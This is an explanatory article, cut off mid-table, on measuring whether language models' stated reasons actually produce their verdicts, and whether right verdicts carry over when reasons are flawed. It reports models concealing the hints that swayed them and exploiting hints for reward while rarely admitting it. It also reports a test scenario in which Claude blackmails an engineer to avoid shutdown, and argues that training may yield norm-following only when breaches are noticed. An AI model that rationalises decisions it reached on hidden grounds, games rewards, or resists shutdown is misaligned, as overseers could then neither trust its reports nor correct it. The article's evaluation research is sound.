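When a model's stated reasons don't lead to its verdict, an evaluator can spot the unfaithful reasoning without running the model again. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) looked for such mismatches in about 65,000 reasoning traces from six models answering multiple-choice questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. They translated the traces into English, removed the final answers, and had another model choose the option that the remaining text supported.

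For every model, the reasoning contradicted the answer more often in Korean than in English. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 87.1% | 77.0% |
| Mismatches among all answers | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Mismatches among wrong answers | 12.9% | 28.1% |
| Mismatches among right answers | 1.5% | 8.9% |

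In Korean, accuracy fell by 10 points, but the share of right answers with contrary reasoning rose about sixfold. An evaluator who compared only the answers would underestimate how much worse the model's reasoning was.

The exact rates are uncertain. The judge model's judgments matched people's on only 62.5% of the 24 traces used to check it, and translation may have garbled some of the Korean reasoning. The judge model could also have been able to answer many of the questions without the traces. If it picked the right option whatever the trace supported, it would miss mismatches between trace and answer when the answer was right, and report mismatches that didn't exist when the answer was wrong.

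A real mismatch between the stated reasons and the verdict is good evidence that the reasons did not produce it, but a match is much weaker evidence that they did, because a model that reached its verdict first could write reasons to fit.

### Planting a cue

Evaluators can detect reasons that fit the verdict but did not produce it by planting a cue in the question and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

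In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to two models trained to reason at length, inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning trace acknowledged it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In a separate experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

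Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. It has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option picked at random, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

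faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Hints in the text influenced 10,276 answers. By the main measure, the traces acknowledged the hints in 7,161 of these answers (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In Young's main measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any trace containing certain keywords as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to three other model judges.

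| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

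The gap is widest for the professor, probably because nearly every trace mentioned the professor but many then argued as if the professor's opinion had played no part. Results also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the higher figure to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model.

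Which text the evaluator reads also matters. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suspects that models suppress mention of the hint in their answers, but many may have replied briefly because the prompt told them to select an option, not to explain it.

A trace that doesn't mention a cue can still affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes traces that failed a cue test and replaces each with three dots. If the answer then changes, the trace affected it. Such a trace is an incomplete account of what produced the answer, which is a lesser fault than being irrelevant to it.

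### Editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues developed several tests based on editing traces in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They replaced a trace with dots, cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it.

Suppose the insurer's model writes, "The policy excludes flood damage. This was flood damage." The evaluator changes "excludes" to "includes", deletes everything after it, and lets the model finish. If the model now approves the claim, the sentence affected the verdict. If it ignores the edited sentence and still rejects the claim, the sentence probably had no effect. But the model might check the policy, correct the mistake and still reject the claim. That is good reasoning, but an evaluator who looked only at the verdict would call it unfaithful.

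Cutting a trace short can also penalize a model for giving complete grounds. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) replaces everything after a given step with filler, and treats the later steps as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. A model that finds a lack of cover in its second step can already reject the claim, but may go on to discuss lateness and waiver because the task requires complete grounds. Replacing those later steps would leave the verdict unchanged, so the test would count them as unfaithful even though the rubric requires them.

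### Removing the reason a model gives

Evaluators can change the case instead of editing the trace. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a man of 54 and candidate B a woman of 26, each with good personal qualities. Across 100 trials, the model chose A 26% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose A 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

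A simple score compares the effect of changing a consideration the model cited with the effect of changing one it didn't:

difference = P(verdict changes | cited consideration changed) − P(verdict changes | uncited consideration changed)

Suppose three models each reject 100 insurance claims, always citing a lack of cover and never the postcode. The evaluator makes two new versions of each claim, one in which the policy covers the loss and one in which the claimant has a different postcode.

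| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change with the cover | 85% | 85% | 20% |
| Verdicts that change with the postcode | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| **Difference** | **80 points** | **50 points** | **0 points** |

Model C's stated reason has no more influence on its verdicts than the postcode does. Model B has a sizeable difference between the two rates, but altering the postcode still changes more than a third of its verdicts, so an evaluator should report both rates as well as the difference. Model A's 5% may be random variation, which the evaluator can check by rerunning the unchanged files.

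The cited reason also has to be decisive. If a claim is both uncovered and late without a waiver, the model should reject it even after the policy changes to cover it. Including such claims would make a faithful model look unfaithful.

Matton and colleagues use a finer measure, because a model may cite a consideration in some runs and not in others. For each consideration, they estimate how much changing it shifts the distribution of answers and how often the model's explanations imply that it mattered. They define faithfulness as the correlation between these two estimates across all the considerations in a question. On medical questions, they found that models sometimes made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced their answers.

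Most details in a moral dilemma may matter, so it can be hard to find an irrelevant one to change, but an evaluator can add one. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) does this by placing an unrelated event before each dilemma. If the event changes the verdict, a justification that discusses only the dilemma leaves out part of the cause.

### Tests on legal and moral judgments

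Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, changed the legal authority while keeping the facts the same. For example, they asked whether the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights violated Article 8, on private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. They told seven open-weight models to name the authority they relied on, and the models did so in 67% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and task.

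The verdicts changed much less often. For this pair of articles, the six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed 31% to 59% of their verdicts. Rewording the question while keeping the same article changed 14% to 23% of verdicts for the five models tested. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a model's naming an authority is poor evidence that its verdict depends on that authority.

But a model may be right to give the same verdict under both articles, so Sadhu and colleagues also looked at cases where the correct verdicts differ. A task about confidentiality agreements had only 12 such cases per model, and the models changed their verdicts in 50% to 67% of them. A model that always applied the right clause correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12.

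Ordinary mistakes could explain nearly all of this shortfall. If a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, its two verdicts differ when both are right or both are wrong:

P(verdict changes) = a² + (1 − a)²

The models answered 58% to 77% of the questions in this task correctly, which gives an expected range of 51% to 65%, almost exactly the observed range. Some of their mistakes may have come from ignoring the clause they named and others from applying it badly, but the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

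In another task, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and had the models choose the holding that fitted the passage. The models changed their choice at most 22% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the passage may have been enough to identify the holding, in which case a careful lawyer would not have changed the answer either.

*JPO* (2026), which trains a model to predict criminal judgments, reports a more encouraging result. Legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the amount of a drug. The model's output changed as it should under the law in 43% of cases before training, 61% after ordinary training on examples and 83% after the new method. The paper presents this as evidence that the model's reasoning drives its prediction. The test shows only that the facts drive the prediction, because a classifier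 that gave no reasons could also pass it.

The training examples also had a faithfulness problem. A teacher model wrote the explanations after seeing the correct judgment, and early versions argued backwards from it. The researchers had to constrain the teacher's prompt to prevent this.

A model may also fail to act on a moral verdict it has reached. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with 248 scenarios that put models under pressure, each paired with a version without it. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes took actions they had judged wrong, while three other models showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. The difference depended on the models' post-training. Faithful reasons for a verdict are therefore not enough to predict what an autonomous system will do.

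All these tests infer a model's reasons from its outputs. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) instead proposes altering the internal features that carry ethically relevant information and seeing whether the verdict changes, while also varying the wording of the case. This could show whether the relevant information produced the verdict, but it requires access to the model's internals.

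### People also find their reasons afterwards

People fail similar tests. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and come up with reasons afterwards. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and suffer no harm. Many people say this was wrong and cite the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. When an interviewer points out that the story rules these out, they often keep the verdict but admit that they can't explain it, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

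Critics reply that many people don't believe the story's claim that nobody was harmed. If so, their stated reason may be the real one, even though it contradicts the story. An evaluator who removes a consideration from a model's prompt faces the same problem, because the model may still assume the consideration applies.

Some judges have described their own work the way Haidt describes moral judgment. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that he decided hard cases by a hunch and wrote the opinion afterwards to justify the result. But writing can also test a hunch, and judges sometimes change their vote because an opinion "won't write". The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom later argued that how a judge arrives at a decision is a separate question from whether the judge can justify it.

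### Whether sound but unfaithful reasons are worth having

Wasserstrom's distinction suggests that a sound justification is useful wherever it came from. The claim is most convincing when a rule settles the case, as in the insurance example, because anyone with the file can confirm the result. A mathematical proof is likewise valid however its author found it.

Even then, a series of sound justifications can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model rejects insurance claims that the policy doesn't cover when they come from one postcode, but approves them when they come from another. Every rejection letter is correct, so a reviewer who reads only those letters will find nothing wrong.

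Checking the reasons is less useful when more than one answer could be reasonable. Either nurse in Matton's example might be a reasonable choice, so a reader could confirm everything the model wrote about the candidates' experience and skills without learning that gender was the deciding factor.

American courts sometimes refuse to accept a stated reason that does not appear to be the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the evidence before the Secretary of Commerce could support asking the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared to be contrived.

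An evaluator can estimate how strongly a sound justification supports its verdict by having the model argue for the opposite verdict and grading both arguments blind. If the opposite argument scores much lower, the original reasons support the verdict even if they didn't produce it. If the two score about the same, the reasons can't explain why the model chose one verdict over the other, and the evaluator has to vary the case to find out what determined the choice.

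## Whether right verdicts carry over to new cases when the reasons are flawed

A system that gives a bad reason for a right verdict may get untested cases wrong. The risk depends on what rule the system actually follows and on which cases it is given next.

### Where two rules disagree

Suppose a system follows a rule that differs from the right one. It gives the right verdict wherever the two rules agree and the wrong verdict wherever they disagree. So for any set of cases:

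error rate = share of the cases on which the two rules disagree

A test measures this share for the test cases only, and it can be very different in another set.

Imagine a system that applies the insurer's rule from the earlier example correctly, except that it ignores waivers. With C for "covered", L for "late" and W for "waived":

right rule: reject = (not C) or (L and not W)

system's rule: reject = (not C) or L

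The rules give different verdicts only on covered claims that were filed late and for which the insurer waived the deadline. If these claims make up 2% of the test cases, the system scores 98%. If a storm then cuts off a whole region and the insurer waives the deadline for everyone there, their share could rise to 30%, and the same system would score 70%.

If no kind of case becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the error rate can grow at most k-fold. In the insurance example, the troublesome claims became 15 times as common, and the error rate rose from 2% to 30%. The flaw might also never matter, for instance if the insurer stopped granting waivers.

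A small test can miss the flaw. If 2% of claims are covered, late and waived, a random sample of 50 claims has a 36% chance of containing none of them, in which case the system would score 100%.

Grading the reasons gives an evaluator more chances to find the flaw. The system also ignores waivers when the policy doesn't cover the loss. Its verdict on those claims is right, but if it cites the missed deadline as a reason, a grader can see the mistake. If such claims make up another 6% of the test, the flaw can show up in 8% of cases instead of 2%.

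The argument is valid, but it applies to the rule that produces the verdicts, which may not be the rule the model states. Only experiments can show how well flawed stated reasons predict later mistakes.

### Networks that missed a condition

Researchers in AI and law met the problem long before there were language models. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

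1. be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men)
2. have paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years
3. be the patient's spouse
4. not be absent from the UK
5. have capital of no more than £3,000
6. live within a certain distance of the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or beyond it if the spouse was an out-patient

He trained three small neural networks, programs that learn to classify from examples, on 2,400 cases labelled "entitled" or "not entitled". Each case contained 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. The networks classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

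Bench-Capon then varied the claimant's age while keeping every other condition satisfied. Two of the networks treated even very young claimants as entitled. The third gave age some weight but put the threshold far too low, and it had the worst score of the three. All three ignored the distance condition.

They could do this because a claimant who failed one condition usually failed others too. Half of the 2,400 cases were refusals, with 200 designed to fail each condition. Bench-Capon assumed that each of the other conditions had an even chance of failing. A network that applied only four conditions would correctly refuse the 800 claims designed around those four and 375 (15 in 16) of the remaining 400. It would make 25 mistakes and score about 99%.

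When he tested the networks on refusals that failed only one condition, their scores fell to between 72% and 77%. He also trained new networks on such refusals. The table compares two networks of the same design, each with a single hidden layer.

| Refusals in the training cases | Score on the original test | Score when refusals fail only one condition |
|---|---|---|
| Could fail several conditions | 99.25% | 72.25% |
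| Failed exactly one condition | 99.25% | 97.91% |

The original test did not distinguish these networks, although one had learned far more of the law. Bench-Capon thought real claims might well resemble the harder test, since people seldom claim a benefit unless they have some chance of getting it, but he noted that this assumes claimants know the conditions.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and wrote a separate test for each of the two difficult conditions. In the age test, every claimant met the other five conditions, so only age and sex decided the verdict. These are the averages over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer.

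| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age and sex | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, refusals could fail several conditions | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, refusals could fail several conditions | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, refusals failed exactly one condition | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, refusals failed exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the separate tests. Someone choosing by the ordinary test would prefer the network in the second row to the one in the third, which had learned both conditions much better. Adding more data helped, though less than the choice of examples did.

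Steging and colleagues also used a real rule, the Dutch law on when someone must repair the damage done by a wrongful act. They reduced it to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. One requirement is imputability, which means the act can be attributed to the person. After training on 500 examples, the networks scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test but often predicted a duty to repair when the act was not imputable.

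The ordinary test could hardly have revealed this. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty to repair fail on imputability alone. Cases without a duty made up half the test, so those 16 accounted for less than 1% of it, and a network that ignored imputability altogether would have scored about 99%.

Steging and colleagues say that the networks were wrong in 87.5% of the cases where imputability was missing, but their other figures suggest a lower rate. The networks got 91% to 94% of the imputability test right, and an eighth of its cases lacked imputability. If all the mistakes were in those cases, the networks got roughly half to three quarters of those cases wrong, which is still very poor.

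None of these networks stated any reasons, so the experiments can't show whether bad reasons give a warning. They show that a network can get a very high verdict score while ignoring part of the law. They also show that an evaluator needs to know the law to detect this, because they have to think of testing age or imputability separately.

### Facts that should make no difference

A language model is trained on far more than 2,400 examples, and nobody can list the conditions it has learned. Evaluators can still add an irrelevant detail to a case and check whether the verdict changes.

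*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, by Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, does this with 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The moral question comes after a story, for example about a picnic or a foul smell, and describes something that happens later. The researchers removed stories that might excuse someone from a duty, such as one about a death in the family.

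In one set of questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, one answer is obviously better. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing that answer by an average of 30 percentage points. Compared with neutral stories, though, they lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any of the models, so almost any unrelated text would have caused most of Llama's drop.

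The stories' emotional content mattered more when the models judged other people's conduct. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B would answer "It's wrong" by 48 percentage points compared with no story, and by 53 compared with a neutral story.

These are small models. The effects were smaller on GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to more powerful systems. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, a related 2026 study, added positive or negative feelings to the situation itself. This reversed up to 20% of the verdicts, and the study also found that more capable models were less susceptible.

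Shaw and colleagues' results on longer dilemmas from an internet forum bear most directly on grading reasons, because the models gave a short justification with each verdict. The stories shifted the probability of a verdict by up to 28 points, but the moral values the justifications appealed to did not change significantly. A grader who checked those values could not have told that the verdict was unstable. However, the values were identified by a classifier that looked for only five broad kinds, and a closer reading might have found changes it missed.

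The wording of a question can also decide the answer. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People tend to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing, and the models did so even more strongly. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", however the question was worded. People showed no such leaning (PsyPost, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

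Suppose a model with this bias answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?", citing loyalty and the risk of being mistaken. It also answers "no" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", now citing the harm to others. Either justification might earn good marks on its own. The model would score 100% on a benchmark that worded every question so that "no" was right, and zero if the questions were reversed.

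In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier findings about language models' moral preferences do not hold.

A change of verdict counts against a model only if the added fact is irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that added context made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose an action that breaks a moral rule. Context about consequences had the largest effect. Under many moral theories, consequences can justify breaking a rule, so a model that responded to them may have been reasoning well.

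### A red herring in an economics exam

Economics problems with a single right answer leave less room to argue about what is relevant. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and a second version of each containing a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but changes nothing (median length 37 words). Thirty-eight language models attempted every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation.

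A model judge compared each answer with a worked solution. When the question asked for an explanation, the results were as follows.

| | Without the red herring | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matched the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Final answer followed from the stated reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |

The answers got worse but looked much the same. The models had reasoned coherently from the wrong starting point, so a grader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the reasons would have noticed almost nothing, but one with a worked solution would have seen the errors.

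Thirty-seven of the 38 models lost accuracy. Models that reason at length by default lost 11 points, and models without a mode for extended reasoning lost 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models also rated the problems with red herrings as slightly easier, though the evidence for this is weak.

The marks for reasoning and for the final answer fell together, which fits Akimitsu's view that the red herring led to flawed reasoning, which led to the wrong answer. But the same model judge gave both marks and knew the right answer, so it may have marked the reasoning down because the answer was wrong. A second model judge agreed on 97.6% of a sample, but it could have done the same.

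The experiment concerns economics, where a derivation with one wrong step rarely gives the right number. A moral or legal question often has only two possible verdicts, so a misled model can still reach the right one. Red herrings might therefore lower verdict scores less in law than in economics while damaging the reasoning just as much. Real case files also contain a lot of irrelevant material that looks relevant.

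The data could also show whether right answers are less likely to carry over to new cases when the reasoning is flawed. Some right answers to the original problems must have rested on reasoning that the judge marked wrong. If adding the red herring made those answers fail more often than answers with reasoning marked right, the marks for reasoning would have predicted failures that the verdicts did not.

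### Changing the one fact that decides the case

An evaluator can add irrelevant facts to a case to find systems that respond to facts they should ignore. To find a system that overlooks relevant facts, like the claims system that ignores waivers, the evaluator has to change a fact that ought to reverse the verdict.

*HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning that includes legal rules, makes two new versions of a case, each with a single fact changed. A decisive edit changes which decision the rules require, while a control edit leaves the right decision the same. The prompt doesn't identify the type of edit.

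Both edits are necessary. A model that repeats its first verdict whatever happens will pass every control edit, and a model that changes its verdict whenever anything looks different will pass many of the decisive ones. A simple score for the two together is:

carry-over rate = cases right in all three versions ÷ cases right in the original version

*HOLogicBench* likewise has a measure that counts only the cases a model got right at first. This keeps ordinary failures out of the score, but it also scores models on different sets of cases. A strong model's set will include more hard cases, so its carry-over rate may look worse than it should.

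Writing good pairs of cases is difficult in law. *PROSE* (2026), which deals with models' bias towards guilty verdicts, has a language model turn a guilty defendant into an innocent one by changing one element of the offence. In a theft case, for example, the defendant might believe that the umbrella she took was hers. The instructions forbid adding people, places or harm, and if the defendant acted more than once, the change must apply to every act that would be enough to convict.

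The instructions also forbid self-defence, necessity, mental disorder and any other doctrine that would excuse the defendant. This keeps the pairs simple, but it leaves out exceptions such as waivers. A model that learned every element of an offence but ignored all the defences could still do well on such pairs.

Tests like these show whether a right verdict carries over. To find out whether the justification would have predicted it, an evaluator has to grade the reasons in the original case as well. Among answers with the right original verdict:

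predictive difference = P(changed case right | sound reasons) − P(changed case right | unsound reasons)

Suppose a model correctly rejects 200 insurance claims. Each claim was filed late, but the insurer waived the deadline, so the only valid ground for rejection is that the policy doesn't cover the loss. The model relies on the lack of cover in 120 answers and on the missed deadline in the other 80. The evaluator then changes each policy to cover the loss, so the insurer must pay. If the model gets 108 of the 120 right (90%) and 32 of the 80 (40%), its reasons were an excellent guide to its accuracy on the new cases. If the rates had been 90% and 88%, the evaluator would have learned almost nothing about new cases from grading the reasons.

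A large difference could still be misleading, because long files make a model more likely to overlook a waiver and to make other mistakes. Bad reasons and later failures could therefore occur together without one causing the other. Comparing several answers to the same file would rule out that explanation. The evaluator should also check whether something easier to measure predicts failure equally well, such as how often the model changes its verdict when asked the same question twice.

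Published tests that change a decisive fact don't seem to make this comparison for moral and legal questions. The closest results are indirect. In LEGIT, models decided an issue wrongly more often after making mistakes on its sub-issues, but the issue and sub-issues belonged to the same case. In RGDT-Bench, choosing answers by their predicted grounds gave hardly more right verdicts than choosing by their predicted verdicts.

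### What training on mathematics and mazes shows

Researchers can also study the link by training two models differently, so that one gives worse reasons than the other, and then comparing them on new problems.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, did this with school mathematics. They trained one model on its own solutions that reached the right final answer, regardless of the steps, and another to imitate solutions written by people. Human raters then looked for mistakes in the steps behind right answers.

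| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistake in the steps |
|---|---|---|
| On final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models gave nearly the same number of right answers, but the one trained on final answers made mistakes in its steps more often. The size of this difference is uncertain. Its error rate was 7.9%, compared with 4.8% for the other model, when counting only mistakes that both raters saw, and 31.7% compared with 18.0% when counting mistakes that either rater saw.

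Uesato and colleagues tested their models on problems from a different and harder collection. Every model got between 60% and 70% of them wrong, with no noticeable pattern by type of training. On this evidence, the models with worse reasoning did not generalize any worse.

One of the faulty answers suggests why. A man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses every two days. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and answers 12. The sentence is nonsense, but the multiplication is right, and the model would probably multiply by three if the period were three days. A grader should mark the sentence wrong without concluding that the method will fail. Also, nobody had chosen the harder problems to expose a particular flaw, whereas the storm example exposes the flaw in the system that ignores waivers.

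Better reasoning did help when some questions could be left unanswered. When a separate scoring model chose 30% of the questions to skip, the rate of wrong answers fell to about a fifth for the model trained on written solutions, but only to about a third for the one trained on final answers. The researchers suggest that sound steps make it easier to tell which answers to trust. This could matter as much as accuracy to an insurer, which could send the doubtful claims to a person.

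Uesato and colleagues warn against applying their results too widely. A wrong step in mathematics usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers also rewards right steps to some extent. They expect this to be less true in other domains. Training on verdicts alone should therefore improve reasoning less in law or ethics, where "permissible" is often the right verdict even when the argument for it is bad.

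*Beyond Semantics* goes further and separates the written steps from the answer almost completely. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze. One group was trained only on mazes and their paths. A second was also trained on traces of the steps a standard search algorithm takes to find each path. For a third, the researchers swapped the traces so that each described the search of an unrelated maze.

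The table gives the share of valid paths. "Caves" are mazes made by a random walk. None of the models had seen this kind of maze in training.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | New mazes of the same kind | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching, without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching, without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
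| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces always wrote wrong traces, yet they usually did better, even on caves. Further training that rewarded valid paths had a similar effect on one of the models trained on correct traces. On mazes with randomly placed walls, its share of valid paths rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

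This shows that wrong written steps do not always lead to failure on new cases. The traces evidently helped the models for reasons unrelated to their meaning. This does not show that the meaning of a language model's legal reasons is also irrelevant to its performance, because the maze models learned an artificial notation and never had to explain anything. Models that have learned from human writing may use the meaning of their own words, and tests that edit a trace can show whether they do. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained an existing language model with 8 billion parameters on the same mazes.

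Another difference is that anyone can check a path through a maze by following it, without needing the trace, whereas a claimant can't check a rejection this way. A rejection letter that described somebody else's claim would be useless to the claimant even if the verdict was right.

### Teaching norms together with their reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's effort to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that offer an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of the scenarios.

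They first had Claude respond to thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved properly, and trained the model on those. They then generated another set of responses with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They again kept only the responses in which Claude behaved properly, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation.

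| Training examples | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Proper behaviour | 15% |
| Proper behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 3% |

Both sets showed the model doing the right thing, so the approved actions alone can't explain the difference. The number of examples can't explain it either, since a similar difference appeared when each set had 8,000. But the extra instructions may have changed more than the reasons. In the set that worked best, they also told Claude to be open about what it was doing and to leave final decisions to people, and the model may have picked up those habits directly.

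A different kind of training gives better evidence of carry-over. In the training examples, a user describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice based on its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. In the tests, Claude itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Even so, misconduct fell to about 1%. This took one twenty-eighth as much text as getting the same result by training on scenarios similar to the tests. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers left out the last step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

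The model could not have done this by repeating actions from its training examples, since none were of the kind tested. It must have learned something more general, perhaps the principles or a picture of Claude as a well-behaved character. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about admirable AI systems also reduced misconduct, but they don't fully understand why. They tested for a few types of misconduct, mostly in small and medium-sized models, and say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they haven't tried.

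### Sound judgment or approved wording

A developer who rewards good justifications may get a model that has learned how good justifications sound. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) supports this worry by arguing that training can respond only to conduct that somebody notices. A model that always follows a norm and one that follows it only when a breach would be noticed behave alike in every episode that training can penalise. Where a breach would go unnoticed, the second model may earn more reward by breaking the norm. Reasoning aloud about the norm doesn't help, because graders score that reasoning too.

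As with waived deadlines, two rules disagree here, this time about cases that nobody will notice. Good marks in training therefore cannot establish which rule a model has learned. The model may not have learned the worse one, since that also depends on what it knew beforehand and on which rule is easier to learn. The argument about rewards also doesn't fully apply to most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, which trained on examples and attached no penalty to breaches. But those examples don't show what a model should do when nobody will notice, either.

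Making a model's behaviour match the rules it states is not enough either. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains for this match by changing either the rules or the behaviour. Changing the behaviour made the model more predictable even to someone who hadn't seen its rules, raising the accuracy of such predictions from 73.0% to 78.5%.

*Self-CTRL* attributes this to the vagueness of the original rules. A model can satisfy a rule such as "be fair to everyone involved" by behaving in a generally decent way, so knowing the rule does little to improve an observer's predictions. The paper also suggests that the model may have followed its rules on the training prompts but not on new ones. Justifications can be vague in the same way, so a grader should give little credit to one that would fit almost any verdict. A reader can work out from "The insurer waived the deadline on 3 May" what should happen if there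 had been no waiver, but can't draw a similar inference from "I have weighed all the circumstances".

To find out what a model has learned from being rewarded for its reasons, an evaluator needs cases where sound judgment and approved wording lead to different verdicts. One way is to keep some norms out of training. *NormGym* (2026), where a model must infer each norm from how other agents interact, trains on 33 norms and tests on 17 others. It compares training a model to act properly, to judge whether others have broken the norm, and to do both.

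In LEGIT's training experiment, rewarding a model for the issues as well as the court's order produced slightly more correct orders. But the test cases came from the same collection of judgments as the training cases, so the experiment did not test whether the improvement carries over to new kinds of cases. An insurer could run a stricter version by training two copies of a model on last year's claims, rewarding one for its verdicts and the other for its verdicts and reasons, and then giving both the claims from the storm.

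## Combining the verdict score and the justification score

An insurer that tests two models on the storm claims will have a verdict score and a justification score for each. It may want to combine them into a single number to choose between the models, and how it combines them can change which model ranks higher.

Suppose, for simplicity, that neither of two models ever gives a sound justification for a wrong verdict. Model A reaches the right verdict in 90% of cases and soundly justifies 60% of those verdicts, so it gets both right in 54% of cases. Model B reaches the right verdict in 80% of cases and soundly justifies 80% of those verdicts, so it gets both right in 64% of cases.

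| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 90 | 80 | A |
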